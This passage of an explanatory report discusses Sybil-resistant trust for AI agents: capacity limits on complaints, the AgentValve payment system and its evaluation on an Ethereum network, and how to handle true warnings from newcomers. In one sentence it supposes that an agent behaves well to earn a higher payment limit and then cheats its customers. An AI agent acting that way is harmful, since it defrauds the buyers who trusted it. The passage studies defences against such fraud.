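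The same limit could apply to warnings, though this use is untested. Suppose a recipient counts a complaint only if a path to the reporter has one unit of unused capacity, and each of the two links into the cluster allows one complaint a week. The recipient would then count at most two complaints a week from the attacker, however many identities the attacker used.

Capacity limits don't prevent an attacker from deceiving an honest agent the way Alice deceived Bob. They would limit Bob's influence to the amount other agents had allowed him, which his repeated comments would soon use up. But each additional agent Alice deceived would give her another way to influence the record.

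### AgentValve

AgentValve, published in October 2026, uses capacity limits to control payments between AI agents on a blockchain. Before a payment goes through, the buyer's software must find one or more paths to the seller that have enough unused capacity. A program on the blockchain then checks the paths, transfers the money and reserves the capacity in a single step.

For example, if E pays C five units through B, the program reserves five units on the link from E to B and five on the link from B to C. Other payments can't use that capacity until E reports on the service or a deadline passes. Without the reservation, several simultaneous payments could rely on the same trust.

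| Buyer's report | What happens to the reserved capacity | Change in direct trust |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Becomes available again | The link from buyer to seller grows by the value of the payment |
| Neutral, or no report before the deadline | Becomes available again | None |
| Negative | Disappears permanently | None |

A new seller can get its first capacity by paying a fee that it can't recover. A TrustRoot, one of a few agents that the design assumes are honest, then gives the seller capacity equal to the fee. A $20 fee therefore allows $20 of buyers' money to be at risk at any one time. Splitting the fee among 1,000 identities doesn't increase the total.

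Zhang and colleagues tested AgentValve on a network derived from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. When they added up to 10,000 Sybil identities, the amount that honest buyers could lose at once stayed at its original limit. That amount grew 10,000-fold under two simpler policies, one based on the number of positive ratings and the other on the reported value of deals. The simpler policies had no cap on total losses, so the comparison mainly confirms that the software follows the theory. It doesn't show that AgentValve is better than other practical defences.

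The researchers also tested an attack resembling slander, in which buyers paid for good service and then gave negative reports to destroy other agents' capacity. AgentValve limits this damage by capping the number of links in each path. With a maximum of 16 links, the attacker in an artificial worst case destroyed 15 units of capacity for each unit it had paid to honest agents. The paper's later discussion puts the maximum at 14. On the Ethereum network, the average ratio peaked at 3.6, when paths could have eight links.

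The protection also blocked many ordinary payments. Of 100 trial payments on the Ethereum network, only 50 went through under the least restrictive limits. The network lacked the capacity for 44 of the others by any route, and the limits on paths blocked the remaining six. All 100 succeeded in a denser artificial network with 8,192 agents. A payment over a single direct link cost roughly $0.04 to $0.21 in network fees, which may be acceptable for a $50 purchase but not for one worth a few cents.

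AgentValve's guarantee holds only if TrustRoots are honest and buyers recognise bad service before the deadline. It limits how much buyers can lose at any one moment, but not their total losses over time. If a seller's fraud takes a month to discover and the deadline is a week, the system will restore the reserved capacity and the seller can cheat again. With a limit of $20, ten such frauds could cost buyers $200. An agent that behaves well can also earn a higher limit and then cheat its customers.

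A malicious buyer can also keep honest buyers from using capacity by repeatedly reserving it and letting the deadline pass. Zhang and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce this denial of service but leave them for future work. AgentValve also applies only when a buyer can choose a seller. The data-export agent can't use it to judge a new customer whom nobody has rated.

### True warnings from newcomers

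Strict limits on new identities can also suppress a true warning. Suppose a firm that joined the shared record yesterday discovers that someone has stolen a supplier's signing key. If the record ignores reporters that have no links to established members, the other firms may keep accepting the stolen key until an established member notices the theft.

This objection is strong against a rule that bars newcomers from reporting anything, but weaker if recipients do a simple check when a newcomer sends a warning. For example, the newcomer could submit a message signed with the stolen key, and the other firms could ask the supplier about it using a phone number they already had.

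An attacker could still use false newcomers (Sybil identities) to trigger large numbers of checks. If 10,000 of them each caused one customer to enter a code, at $2 of time and trouble per check, the total cost to customers would be $20,000. A limit of 50 checks a day would reduce this to $100 a day. But if only ten of 1,000 newcomer warnings in a day were true, choosing 50 at random would give each true warning a 5% chance of being checked.

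The operator can improve those odds by starting with warnings that match something in the recipient's own logs. An established member could also sponsor a newcomer's warning with some of its own capacity. The sponsor would have a reason to examine the evidence, and an attacker couldn't gain unlimited influence by adding identities. Sponsorship would still favour newcomers that already know a member.

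The operator should independently verify evidence against a subject before isolating it, however many newcomers make the same accusation. Some true warnings will still have little effect, especially when the newcomer has no sponsor and can't share its evidence. To estimate how many, the operator could investigate a random sample of the warnings it set aside, then relax the limits if too many prove correct.
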